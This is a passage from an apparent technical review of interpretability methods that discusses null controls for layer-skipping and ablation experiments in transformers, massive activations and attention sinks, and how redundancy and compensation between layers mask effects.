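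The choice of metric affected the result too. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes. When Kousar and Zia used the log-probability of the correct class instead, the real and shuffled ablations differed for almost every mixer, though by no more than about 0.1 nats. The rank of the correct class among the 1,000 options hardly differed, so they interpret the log-probability differences as changes in the model's confidence. D(s,l) is also continuous, so small but statistically significant differences from a null would be unsurprising.

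The results also depended on the inputs. On images with added noise, removing the first Mamba mixer did 4.1 points more damage than its scrambled version, although the two did similar damage on clean images. At a higher image resolution, the average content effect was +0.23 points when the researchers recomputed the reference means, but disappeared when they reused the means from the original resolution. This is a reason to compute a language model's reference means on the same kind of prompt that the experiment uses.

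### Removing groups of mixers

The near-zero content effects do not mean that MambaVision's mixers carry nothing. Removing the six attention mixers of MambaVision-T one at a time caused losses totaling 2.96 points, but removing them together caused a loss of 20.58 points. Across the three models and both mixer types, the loss from removing a whole group was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each mixer alone.

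A control for this result must match the alignment between perturbations as well as the size of each one. Removing two mixers that write in similar directions moves the stream further than removing two that write at right angles. Two vectors of length 1 add up to length 2 if they are aligned, but only 1.41 if they are at right angles. Shuffling each mixer's channels independently destroys the alignment, so Kousar and Zia also applied the same shuffle to all the mixers in a stage, which preserves it. For the attention group, independent shuffles caused a drop of 4.22 points and shared shuffles a drop of 7.81. Alignment therefore accounts for some of the damage, but the drop from actually removing the mixers was still 12.77 points larger than the drop from shared shuffles.

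Evidently, the model can do without a mixer's content only while other mixers of the same type remain. This compensation was much harder to find in pairs. Of the four attention pairs that interacted most strongly, only one compounded more than a pair of aligned, shuffled perturbations did.

Kousar and Zia also removed only the part of Mamba's computation that depends on the image. They replaced the values that control what each Mamba mixer stores and retrieves with averages over images, keeping a separate average for each position. Across the three models, this did 20% to 32% as much damage as removing all the Mamba mixers. To check that the method could detect dependence on the input, they applied it to a small Mamba language model that had to copy random sequences. For two of the three sets of values, replacing that set alone reduced copying accuracy from 19% to zero.

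All these results concern image classification accuracy. Kousar and Zia did not measure D(s,l), test a language transformer, or remove whole layers. Their results are a reason to run the same control on layer-skipping experiments, but we can't estimate from them how those experiments would turn out.

### A proposal for D(s,l)

The null carries over to D(s,l) with few changes. The following procedure is a proposal that combines the method of Kousar and Zia with the skipping experiment:

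1. Skip source layer s and measure D(s,l) for every reader layer above it. Call this the real disturbance.
2. Run the prompt again with layer s in place, and add −c_s to its output with the channels shuffled. Measure D(s,l) again.
3. Repeat with at least ten shuffles, each fixed across tokens and prompts, and average the results. This is the null disturbance.
4. Subtract the null disturbance from the real one, and compute an interval by resampling prompts.

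Using the same shuffle at every token preserves the angles between the vectors that the layer writes at different tokens. If the layer writes nearly the same vector at every token, the shuffled vectors are also nearly the same.

The table shows what three pairs of layers might look like. All the numbers are invented.

| Pair | Real disturbance | Null disturbance, average and standard deviation | Difference |
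|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.78 ± 0.04 | +0.02 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.25 ± 0.03 | +0.55 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.60 ± 0.05 | −0.45 |

Pairs A and B would have the same colour on a heatmap, but in pair A any vector of the same length disturbs the reader about as much, so the value of 0.80 is no evidence of reuse. In pair B, the reader responds specifically to the direction the source writes in. Pair C has a low real value, but most other vectors of the same size would disturb the reader strongly. The source may write in directions that this reader has learned to ignore, or the shuffle may have put large values where the reader is unusually sensitive.

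Pair B would still not establish reuse. Kousar and Zia point out that C captures any dependence on the direction of the removed vector, including any general sensitivity the network has to that direction. The source might also be writing the same vector on every input. Applying the procedure to mean ablation, with c̄_s − c_s as the perturbation, rules out this second possibility.

If D(s,l) is a maximum over tokens, the researcher should compute the maximum for each shuffle and average the ten results, instead of taking one maximum over all ten shuffles. Ten shuffles are also too few to test a single pair by counting how many match or exceed the real disturbance. Even if the real disturbance exceeds all ten, the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 shuffles, and many more when testing thousands of pairs.

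### Whether a scrambled vector is a fair control

A shuffled vector is one the model would never produce, so it can cause a distribution shift of its own. In DeiT-Small, removing the first layer's attention output lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, but the shuffled perturbation lowered it by 10.1. In this case, the null greatly overstates the effect of a harmless perturbation of that size. A null this destructive can hide a real content effect or make an important layer look unimportant.

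Kousar and Zia have fairly good evidence that this did not drive the result in MambaVision-T. Across mixers, the damage from sign flips closely followed the damage from shuffles, with a rank correlation of 0.91, even though flipping signs leaves every channel at its usual magnitude. They also tried resample ablation, which replaces each mixer's output with its output on another image. This ranked the mixers almost exactly as mean ablation did, but tended to do more damage. The replacement is an output the mixer actually produces, but the perturbation is larger than in mean ablation, because the difference between two independent outputs is about √2 times as long as the difference between one output and the average.

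Matching the size also leaves the normalisation problem unsolved. In the example with the stream (3, 4), removing the 4 shortens the stream from 5 to 3. Suppose the stream has many other coordinates, all zero, and a shuffle moves the −4 into one of them. The stream then lengthens to 6.4, and the reader outputs 3/6.4 = 0.47. The null disturbance is 0.22 and the real one is 0.67. The difference of 0.45 looks like a content effect, although the reader uses nothing that the source wrote. Holding the length at its clean value in both runs makes both disturbances zero. A researcher should therefore compare the real and null disturbances twice, once with the normalisation factors frozen and once with them free to change.

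Hu and colleagues show that a random control can be much fairer in one model than in another. In Qwen3-32B, they took 72 reworded questions that the model had answered wrongly and moved the state after layer 54 halfway towards its value on the original wording. This corrected 51.4% of the answers, whereas random vectors of the same length corrected 2.8%. In Gemma 4 31B, random vectors of matched length added at layer 38 strongly disrupted previously correct answers. A researcher who used only this control could mistake almost any less destructive vector for a meaningful one.

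For Gemma, Hu and colleagues therefore tried vectors from other questions, each pointing from the state on a reworded question to the state on its original. These did much less harm than random vectors, and could bring the state at layer 45 closer to its value on the original wording. They also tested a reflected version of each vector, which had the same length and brought the layer-38 state equally close to the original. For 38 of 48 questions, the reflected vectors reduced the difference at layer 45 more, on average, than the unreflected ones did. Vectors taken from real examples therefore did better than random vectors, but usually not better than a control that matched more of their geometry.

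Another approach is to build the control from features already active in the model's state. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split the state into features and removes a chosen set. As a control, it removes other active features, picked at random until their combined vector is about as long as that of the chosen set. This is less artificial than noise, but the control features may carry information that the model's output depends on. The test is therefore harder to pass, because the chosen features must matter more than others of about the same total size.

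### What random directions control for

Random directions are the most common control in work on individual directions in the residual stream, and they are most convincing when researchers use many of them. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests whether models can report where in a text someone has added a concept vector to their internal state. To check whether models can locate any large disturbance, it repeats the test with random vectors of the same length, using 200 directions for each of three random seeds. Over 180,000 trials per model, accuracy was 0.84% for Qwen, 6.71% for Llama and 0% for Gemma, far lower than with concept vectors.

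Many studies use far fewer random draws. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) finds no systematic change when it replaces its main direction with random ones, but this result comes from a single generation run. *DV-Lens* (2026) edits selected columns of a model's weight matrices and pairs each edit with one random edit of the same size. The real edits succeeded 30.82% of the time on average and the random ones 3.13%. An average over 144 settings is less vulnerable to an unlucky draw than any one setting, but the paper acknowledges that the comparison does not measure how the control varies between draws.

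The variation can be large. For the first block of Swin-T, Kousar and Zia found a content effect of +1.65 points with one shuffle and +0.32 with ten. In the largest MambaVision model, three mixers seemed to have content effects with one shuffle, but none of these effects was significant with ten.

A random direction can also fail to control for the size of the perturbation, even if it and the direction being tested are both vectors of length 1. Researchers often "project out" a direction, which removes whatever part of the state lies along it. A state of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions typically has a component of about 1 along a random direction, but it might have a component of 20 along a direction found by a probe. Removing the probe's direction would then change the state by about twenty times as much.

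Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, controls for the amount of variation removed. The experiments use small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, and a few pretrained ones. Along with ordinary random directions, Jiang removed random directions along which the states' variation was within 20% of that along the probe's direction. These controls never reduced accuracy by more than 0.4% of its margin over chance. On the bracket task, removing the probe's direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third, so the amount of variation removed does not explain the drop.

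When many directions are removed at once, a large loss of accuracy is weak evidence about which directions matter, because the control, removing random directions, also causes a large loss. When Jiang removed 32 of the 128 dimensions in one layer of the bracket-task transformer, the model lost 83% of its accuracy above chance if the directions came from probes and 4% if they were random. With 100 dimensions removed, the losses were 93% and 59%.

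Jiang also found that an intervention may fail to remove the content it targets. After deleting a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered states, and it was generally about as accurate as the first because the information was still there in other directions. The same check is useful after skipping a layer. If a new probe can still recover the relevant content from the residual stream, then finding that skipping the layer disturbs a later layer no more than the null does not show that the later layer doesn't use that content.

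A control may change the model's output even when it leaves the measured behaviour unchanged. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a random direction at every layer barely changed how many answers showed the behaviour under study. In two sets of 50 answers, the counts were 19 and 23, against 21 and 23 without an intervention. Yet the wording changed in 42 and 44 of the answers. This is reassuring, because the control has to alter something to test whether the behaviour survives a disturbance. It also suggests that D(s,l) could be well above zero under a random control even when the measured behaviour looks unaffected.

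### Random layers and comparisons across depth

Researchers who remove several layers at once often compare the result with that of removing the same number at random. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, did this with Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 6 layers with ordinary attention and 18 with a faster variant called linear attention. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The intact model had a perplexity of 7.6.

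Removing the six ordinary attention layers raised perplexity to 625. Removing six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average over five trials, about 66 times as much. But that average depends almost entirely on one trial that removed layer 0, the first layer, and reached a perplexity of 204,370. The other four trials, which kept layer 0, averaged about 350. If we exclude the outlier, removing the attention layers did more damage than removing random layers.

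Borobia and colleagues say that the high variance calls for caution. The problem is partly the position of the removed layers. Layer 0 uses linear attention, so removing the ordinary attention layers never removes it, while a random choice of six of the 24 layers includes it a quarter of the time. Some early layers are critical for reasons that have little to do with the content of a particular prompt, so removing even one of them can dominate the results of a random control. A fairer control would exclude layer 0 from the random choice, or choose random layers at depths similar to those of the target layers. With so few trials, it is also better to report every result than an average.

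Randomly chosen layers also differ in how much they change the stream. Borobia and colleagues measured the size of each layer's change relative to the length of its input. It was 1.98 for layer 0, and averaged 0.50 for the other linear layers and 0.59 for the ordinary attention layers. Across the layers of this model, the size of the change had a correlation of 0.55 with the accuracy lost when the layer was removed. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, their other hybrid model, the correlation was 0.27. Size therefore accounts for about 30% and 7% of the variation in accuracy loss, which makes it only a partial guide to the damage from removing a layer.

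The choice of outcome also matters here, since a control can match the real ablation simply because both have broken the model. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 0.210 after removing the ordinary attention layers and 0.206 after removing six random layers. Both scores are so low that they leave little room for a difference, and they don't reflect the very large variation in perplexity.

Researchers can compare depths fairly by applying perturbations of equal size at each one. Hu and colleagues did this for the 72 questions that Qwen3-32B answered wrongly. At each of six layers, they moved the state the same distance towards its value on the original wording. The correct answer's margin improved by only 0.02 at layer 40, but by 0.47 at layer 54 and 0.42 at layer 56. Since the size was the same, the differences must come from the position and direction of the change.

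A similar test could help explain the contrast between early and late layers in Llama 3.1 70B. A researcher could subtract just enough of each layer's contribution to equal, say, 2% of the stream's length at that point, rather than the whole contribution, and then measure D(s,l). If late layers still disturb the layers above them much less than early layers do, the size of their contributions does not fully explain their weak influence. If the contrast disappears, the layers above them are as sensitive as those above early layers, and late layers have little influence because their contributions are small relative to the stream. Late layers would still have less influence when the model runs normally, but this would no longer be evidence that they write in directions that other layers do not use.

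## Layers that supply constants every later layer depends on

A layer that writes the same vector on every prompt can still cause a disturbance far larger than its size-matched null. Many language models have an early layer that writes a very large constant vector, and almost every layer above it responds.

In the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, a typical entry of the residual stream has a magnitude of about 0.2, but the largest exceeds 2,000. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls such values massive activations, loosely defined as those with a magnitude above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median. In a short sentence, at most four of about 40,000 values qualify. They occur in the same two entries of the vector on every input, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, and in Mixtral-8x7B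 they also occur at words such as "and" and "of".

Tokens with massive activations usually become attention sinks, which draw a large share of the attention from later tokens whatever the text says.

### From an early MLP to the attention patterns of later layers

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace the process in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention part of each early layer applies the same linear map to it on every prompt. These maps turn the token's state towards a particular direction.
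2. In one or two early layers, the MLP strongly amplifies states that point in this direction and writes very large values into a few entries of the stream.
3. The stream carries these values upwards. The layers in between typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same entries.
4. Before each later layer, normalisation divides the state by its own size, which depends almost entirely on the large entries. The result is nearly the same vector every time.
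5. Each attention head computes a nearly fixed key from this vector. In many heads, the queries of other tokens match that key better than they match ordinary keys, so the first token gets most of the attention.
6. One or a few of the last layers write large values of the opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations.

A small example shows how step 4 removes information. Suppose the first token's state is (2000, −1500, 3, 1) on one prompt and (2000, −1500, −2, 4) on another. Both have a root mean square of about 1,250, so later layers receive (1.6, −1.2, 0.002, 0.001) and (1.6, −1.2, −0.002, 0.003). Normalisation shrinks the last two entries, which differed clearly between the prompts, to nearly zero. In each of seven models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first, so it hardly matters which token comes first.

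*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token, which acts as the sink, has much shorter keys and values than other tokens. It attributes the high attention the sink receives despite its short keys to the small angle between its key and the queries. Because the sink's values are also short, a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) therefore treats the sink as a gate that reduces a head's output as its attention to the first token increases.

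Researchers disagree about the details of step 2. Sun, Canziani and colleagues assume that the MLP's activation function leaves the relevant values almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that this holds approximately in only one of the six models they examined. They attribute the amplification to a single entry of the MLP's input, which is entry 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, this entry was 8.8 at the first token, while every other entry was below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the MLP random vectors, it produced massive activations of up to about 400 if they moved the largest value into entry 894, but not if they moved it into other entries.

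Layers below the one that writes the massive activations may therefore matter too. If such a layer helps set the trigger, skipping it could prevent the massive activations from forming and change later layers as much as skipping the writing layer itself would. This is an inference from the mechanism, which Mao and colleagues tested inside one MLP.

### Removing one MLP output at one token in LLaMA3 8B

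Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested the link between massive activations and attention sinks. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed the first layer's MLP output at the first token and left it in place at every other token.

The sink rate is the share of a layer's heads that give the first token at least 0.3 of their attention on average. It is normally between 0.85 and 1.0, but after the intervention it was 0 in every layer. The first token's state is normally at least a hundred times as long as other tokens' states, but after the intervention it stayed within twice their length.

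They also measured the entropy of the representations, which is low when the states of all the tokens in a prompt lie mostly along one direction and high when they spread over many. The entropy normally fell to 0.02 bits in the middle layers, but stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits after the intervention.

The change in entropy is weaker evidence than it seems, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one very long state is enough to make the entropy low. Suppose the first token's state has length 100 and 100 other tokens have states of length 1. The squared lengths add up to 10,100, of which the first token supplies 10,000, so a single direction accounts for at least 99% of the total, however varied the other 100 states are. The loss of the sinks is more relevant to layer ablation, because it shows that one output at one token affected attention in all the later layers.

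The result is less clear-cut in other models. Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M develop massive activations in several stages, so the researchers had to ablate two layers in Qwen and four in Pythia. They also report cases in which sinks persisted even though the entropy had risen.

### Tracing massive activations to a single layer

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that massive activations first emerge in one particular layer of each model. Their main case is Qwen3-4B, where the first token's state vector suddenly becomes very long at layer 7. This happened at the same layer for common-sense questions, mathematics, logic and open-ended text, and for inputs from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens. From that layer on, the vector's direction was nearly the same across inputs and changed little through the middle layers. Qwen3-4B has no special starting token,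 so a fixed embedding can't explain the similarity across inputs.

Shi and colleagues list such a layer for each of ten models from the Phi, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, always between layers 2 and 7. This is good evidence that the sudden increase is common and that its position does not depend on the prompt.

The evidence that one layer is solely responsible for massive activations is weaker. Removing that layer's MLP did not stop them from appearing in the middle layers, though they then faded. When only the normalisation before the MLP was removed, they lasted but were much smaller.

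The layer's position also depends on the model version and perhaps on the method. Shi and colleagues identify layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 in its instruction-tuned version, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented massive activations in LLaMA3 8B by intervening in the first layer. Both could be right, since removing an early contribution may stop a later layer from amplifying the state. Researchers should therefore record the length of the first token's state after every layer of the model they are studying before interpreting a skipping experiment.

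### A large disturbance from a constant

Suppose source layer s writes 5 on every prompt, and reader layer l adds this 5, without normalisation, to an input-specific 1 from elsewhere. The reader normally outputs 6. If we skip layer s, the reader loses only the constant and outputs 1, so D(s,l) = 5/6, or about 0.83. Mean ablation replaces layer s's output with its mean, which is also 5, so the reader still outputs 6 and the disturbance is 0.

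Sun, Chen and colleagues found the same contrast in real models. They changed only the massive activations, at the layer where these first appear, and measured perplexity on WikiText. Setting them to zero raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729 in LLaMA2-13B and from 5.47 to infinity in LLaMA2-7B. Setting them to their average values left perplexity unchanged to two decimal places in both models. Zeroing an equal number of entries of ordinary size did no harm. They didn't measure D(s,l), but skipping a layer that writes these values would probably disturb most later layers. This could also help explain the extreme perplexity after Borobia and colleagues removed layer 0 of a hybrid model, although they did not test for it.

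The resulting disturbance can look specific to the prompt even though the missing vector does not depend on the prompt. Suppose a head in the reader layer gives the first token, which is the sink, a weight of 0.9 and an ordinary token a weight of 0.1. The sink's value is 0 and the ordinary token's value is 10, so the head outputs 1. If the sink disappears and all the attention moves to the ordinary token, the head outputs 10, a change of 9. In general, when a head that gives a weight of A to a zero-valued sink loses the sink completely, its output changes by A/(1 − A) times the original output. The extra output comes from the ordinary tokens, so it varies with the text.

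Neither the local test nor the future-token test rules out this problem. In the local test, subtracting c_s from the reader's input also removes the massive activations, because the layers in between add little to the entries that hold them. The future-token test always skips the source layer at the first token. A layer that writes massive activations should therefore produce a line of high values across both matrices.

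This mechanism probably can't explain the whole contrast between early and late layers that Csordás and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer after the one that writes the massive activations does not remove them. If the 70B model resembles the ten models Shi and colleagues list, constants at the first token could explain high values in the first few source layers, but not in the dozens of layers after them.

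### Using a constant is not reusing a result

A high D(s,l) is arguably correct in these cases, because later layers do use what the source wrote and even seem to depend on it. Shi and colleagues masked the largest entries of the first token's state in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, fell from 80.3% to 49.2%, about chance.

The value that the later layers need is fixed, so the model could store it in its weights. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every attention head. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues similarly describe the near-constant states as "implicit parameters". A layer that reads such a parameter depends on it but isn't reusing another layer's results, since a constant can't carry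 an intermediate result from one step of a calculation to the next.

In a model that begins every prompt with the same special token, the state at that position is the same on every prompt, at every layer, because the first token can't attend to anything after it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two interpretations of sinks: heads may use the sink as a null position when no token is worth attending to, or the model may store information there for later. The second interpretation could mean that sinks hold more than a constant, but it can't apply to the first token if the information comes from the rest of the prompt.

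A sink at a full stop is different because that token can gather information from the text before it, and because its location depends on the prompt. Sun, Chen and colleagues set massive activations to their averages but kept them at the tokens where they had occurred. Their result therefore shows that the exact values hardly matter, but not whether later layers use the location of the first full stop.

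### Checks for a skipping experiment

None of these studies tested the following checks on D(s,l), so they are proposals.

Researchers can report D(s,l) at the first token separately from its maximum or average over all other positions. If every prompt starts with the same special token, the disturbance there can't be evidence of reuse, but it may be the largest value at any position for many pairs of layers. Excluding the first token from the measurement is not enough, because the loss of its normal keys and values also changes what later tokens compute.

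Mean ablation should use a separate mean for each position, so that a massive activation at the first token stays there. Suppose one entry is 2,500 at the first token and close to 0 at the other 99 tokens of every prompt. The average over all positions is 25. Mean ablation with this value would remove 99% of the massive activation from the first token and insert 25 at every other token, which is over 100 times the typical magnitude in LLaMA2-7B.

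Sinks at punctuation marks need different treatment because their positions vary between prompts. If one prompt in twenty has a massive activation of 2,500 at position 12, the average for that position is 125, and mean ablation would insert that value into all twenty prompts. Averaging over the first full stops of many prompts, and using that average only at first full stops, works better.

The simplest way to **restore only the sink token's state** is to skip layer s at every position except the first. The first token attends only to itself, so its state stays normal in all later layers. If the starting token is fixed, this restores the constant but no information about the prompt. A second run does the opposite and skips layer s only at the first token. If D(s,l) at the other tokens is 0.90 after a full skip, 0.85 after skipping only at the first token and 0.10 after skipping everywhere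 else, the reader depends on layer s mainly for the constant.

Related interventions have worked for other measures. The 2025 experiment in LLaMA3 8B changed a single token and tracked the sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* also describes models that save memory by keeping only recent tokens available to attention. Their perplexity jumps by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens drop out, and keeping four initial tokens brings it back down. For sinks at punctuation marks, restoring the state is less informative, because it also restores any information from the text that those tokens carry.

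A layer can supply constants without massive activations, so it is better to measure directly how constant its output is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation. One variant had a largest activation of 153, against 3,818 in the standard model, but a higher share of sinks, at 61% against 46%. A more general measure is the squared length of the layer's average contribution at a position, divided by the average squared length of its contributions there. It equals 1 if the layer always writes the same vector. In the earlier example, where the layer writes 6 for plural subjects and 4 for singular ones, it is 25/26, or 0.96. The small remainder contains everything the layer writes about the subject, so even a value close to 1 does not rule out reuse.

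## Reading small effects when layers are redundant or compensate

If removing a source layer barely changes a reader layer, the reader didn't need the source's contribution in that run, but it may still have used that contribution when the source was present. Another layer may supply the same information, or the layers in between may change their output to compensate.

### When either of two layers is enough

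Suppose two source layers write the numbers x1 and x2, and a reader layer adds min(1, x1 + x2), without normalisation. On some prompt, both sources write 1.

| Removed | x1 + x2 | Reader's output | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | – |
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing either layer alone leaves the output at 1, so a heatmap would show no connection from either layer to the reader, even though together they determine everything the reader adds. The local test also gives zero for both layers, because it too removes one source at a time.

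Attention can level off in the same way. Suppose two layers each add 5 to one token's attention score (the match between query and key), and the only other token has a score of 0. The head gives the first token a weight of 0.99995. Removing one layer lowers the score from 10 to 5, but the weight only falls to 0.993. Removing both layers lowers the weight to 0.5. If the first token's value is 1 and the other's is 0, removing one layer changes the head's output by 0.007, and removing both changes it by 0.5.

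In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, on which ablation relies. In the philosopher David Lewis's version, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this test the breaking depends on neither. This is an example of overdetermination, where two or more causes are present and each is sufficient for the effect.

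In preemption, one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle a moment before Billy's would have. Similarly, an active component in a neural network can suppress a backup that would otherwise do the same job. Mueller expects ablation to find the active component and miss the backup until the active component is removed. However, if the backup takes over completely, ablation misses the active component too, because the final effect stays the same. D(s,l) can help detect this, since the backup's own contribution changes when the researcher removes the active component.

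Mueller also warns that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The earlier eraser example has the same structure. Skipping layer s changes layer k, and skipping k changes layer l, each with a disturbance of 1, but skipping s leaves l unchanged. Large values in the matrix for s on k and for k on l therefore do not imply a large value for s on l.

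In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several components were each sufficient for the same result. When components push towards the same result, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. That effect can be small. If 20 layers each supply a twentieth of what a later layer uses, removing one causes a disturbance of about 0.05, and a researcher who ignores values below 0.1 will discard all 20. Mueller adds that such omissions may be systematic, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

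### Models that keep working without some of their layers

Before transformers existed, researchers found that deep networks can tolerate missing layers. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) reports that deleting any one layer of VGG, an image classifier without residual connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one module of a 110-layer residual network trained to classify images had little effect, though deleting a module that lowers the image's resolution did somewhat more damage. The residual network has 54 modules, and its residual connections let a signal pass through or around each one, so there are 2^54 paths from input to output. Deleting a module removes half of them. The paper concludes that the paths do not depend strongly on each other and behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined.

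Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran similar tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. They deleted one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers, and found that the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping middle layers did less damage than deleting them.

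Swapping two neighbouring layers helps test for reuse because both still contribute to the residual stream. If layers 10 and 11 are swapped, layer 11 no longer receives what layer 10 wrote, but layer 12 still receives something from both. The small damage suggests that neighbouring middle layers rarely need each other's output in the original order. It is weak evidence about connections over longer distances, because a swap mostly preserves them.

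Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, altered larger groups of layers, mainly in the 32-layer Llama2-7B. They skipped the middle layers, ran them in reverse or random order, or gave them all the same input and averaged their outputs. Performance declined gradually in each case. Reversing or shuffling the layers did less damage than skipping them, so layers still contributed something useful when run out of order. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one was much worse than skipping them. The researchers conclude that the middle layers use a common representation but perform different functions.

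The researchers had reasoned that some layers might add to the stream only after others had prepared the input. Running the averaged group three times in a row did work better than running it once, and the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the group. But this improvement could come from restoring the size of the group's total contribution, which averaging shrinks, without any layer using another's result. If 20 layers each add a vector to the same input, averaging their outputs adds only a twentieth of the sum, and about 20 repetitions would restore the usual amount.

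Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed far more layers. For each block length n, they found the block whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions at the last token, and deleted it:

```
d = (1/π) · arccos( h_l · h_(l+n) / (‖h_l‖ ‖h_(l+n)‖) )
```

A right angle gives d = 0.5. The chosen blocks usually lay deep in the model. The researchers then repaired the models with a small amount of further training. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed nearly flat and then dropped suddenly to chance after they had removed 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, but only about 20% in Qwen models. After repair, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

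Mathematics is the main exception to this robustness. Sun, Pickett and colleagues found the steepest declines on GSM8K, a math benchmark, and ARC, a set of science exam questions. When they gave the middle layers the same input, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. Gromov and colleagues report that removing any number of layers harms performance on GSM8K. The two groups disagree about HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Sun, Pickett and colleagues count it among the less sensitive tasks, while Gromov and colleagues report that any pruning harms performance on it.

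These studies measure the model's output, so they cannot establish whether its layers use each other's results. A model may survive the loss of a layer because no other layer used it, because others supplied the same information, or because later layers compensated. The choice of layers also matters, because a block whose output closely resembles its input has done little to change the stream's direction, so deleting it is a small perturbation. If the model is trained further after the deletion, a small effect is even weaker evidence against reuse, since it shows that the remaining layers can learn to work without the deleted ones, not that they could before. The failures on mathematics are better evidence about reuse than the successes on other tasks. Running layers in the wrong order keeps their weights in the model but breaks the sequence of steps, and the tasks that suffer most are those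 that seem to need such a sequence.

### A four-layer window that no single layer could match

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, describe a case of partial redundancy in Laya, a 28-layer model with 421 million parameters that picks one of several answer options. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token where the model computes the option's score. To test whether the model followed the name or the description, the researchers paired each name with another option's description. On 320 such questions, their fine-tuned version chose the option with the correct name over the one with the correct description 66.9% of the time.

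When Khan and colleagues stopped each marker from attending to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17, this rate fell by about 51 points, to 16.2%. The largest effect from a single layer was 41.2 points, at layer 16, and only layers 13, 17 and 20 also reached five points. They conclude that several layers read the name redundantly.

The redundancy is limited, since blocking layer 16 alone produced about four fifths of the window's effect. Blocking layers 16 to 19 worked about as well as blocking 14 to 17, so layers 16 and 17, which are in both windows, may account for most of the effect. Searching one layer at a time would have found the right part of the model here but underestimated how much the decision depended on the name.

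When names and descriptions agree, the same model's answers are close to fully overdetermined, because either source is nearly enough on its own. With the original names, the model answered 90.3% of the questions correctly. Blocking the names in all 28 layers left accuracy at 90.6%, and blocking the descriptions left it at 88.4%. The model's reliance on names appeared only when the names and descriptions conflicted.

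Khan and colleagues also examined two versions trained on examples with shuffled names. These versions followed a misplaced name only 11.2% and 15.9% of the time, and blocking the names lowered the rates to 4.7% and 8.4%. When the researchers blocked the descriptions instead, the rates rose to between 56% and 58%. The models were still using the names, but blocking them had a small effect because the descriptions normally outweighed them.

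These interventions blocked one attention route instead of removing whole layers, and the researchers measured the model's choices instead of D(s,l). The questions were also synthetic.

### The Hydra effect

In the cases above, the remaining sources keep doing what they did before. A later layer can also change its behaviour after an ablation and so offset part of the damage. McGrath and colleagues call one form of this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They tested Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of":

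1. Run the model and find its most likely next token. Measure how much each layer directly adds to that token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.
2. Apply resample ablation to one attention layer at the last position, using 15 replacement prompts because individual results vary a lot.
3. Measure the direct effects of the later layers again.
4. Add up their changes and compare the total with what the ablated layer normally contributed.

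In the paper's examples, ablating one attention layer caused a later one, layer 20, to raise the logit of the most likely token more than it normally does. The other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLPs normally lower that logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, if a layer normally added 2 to the logit, ablating it would lower the final logit by only 0.6.

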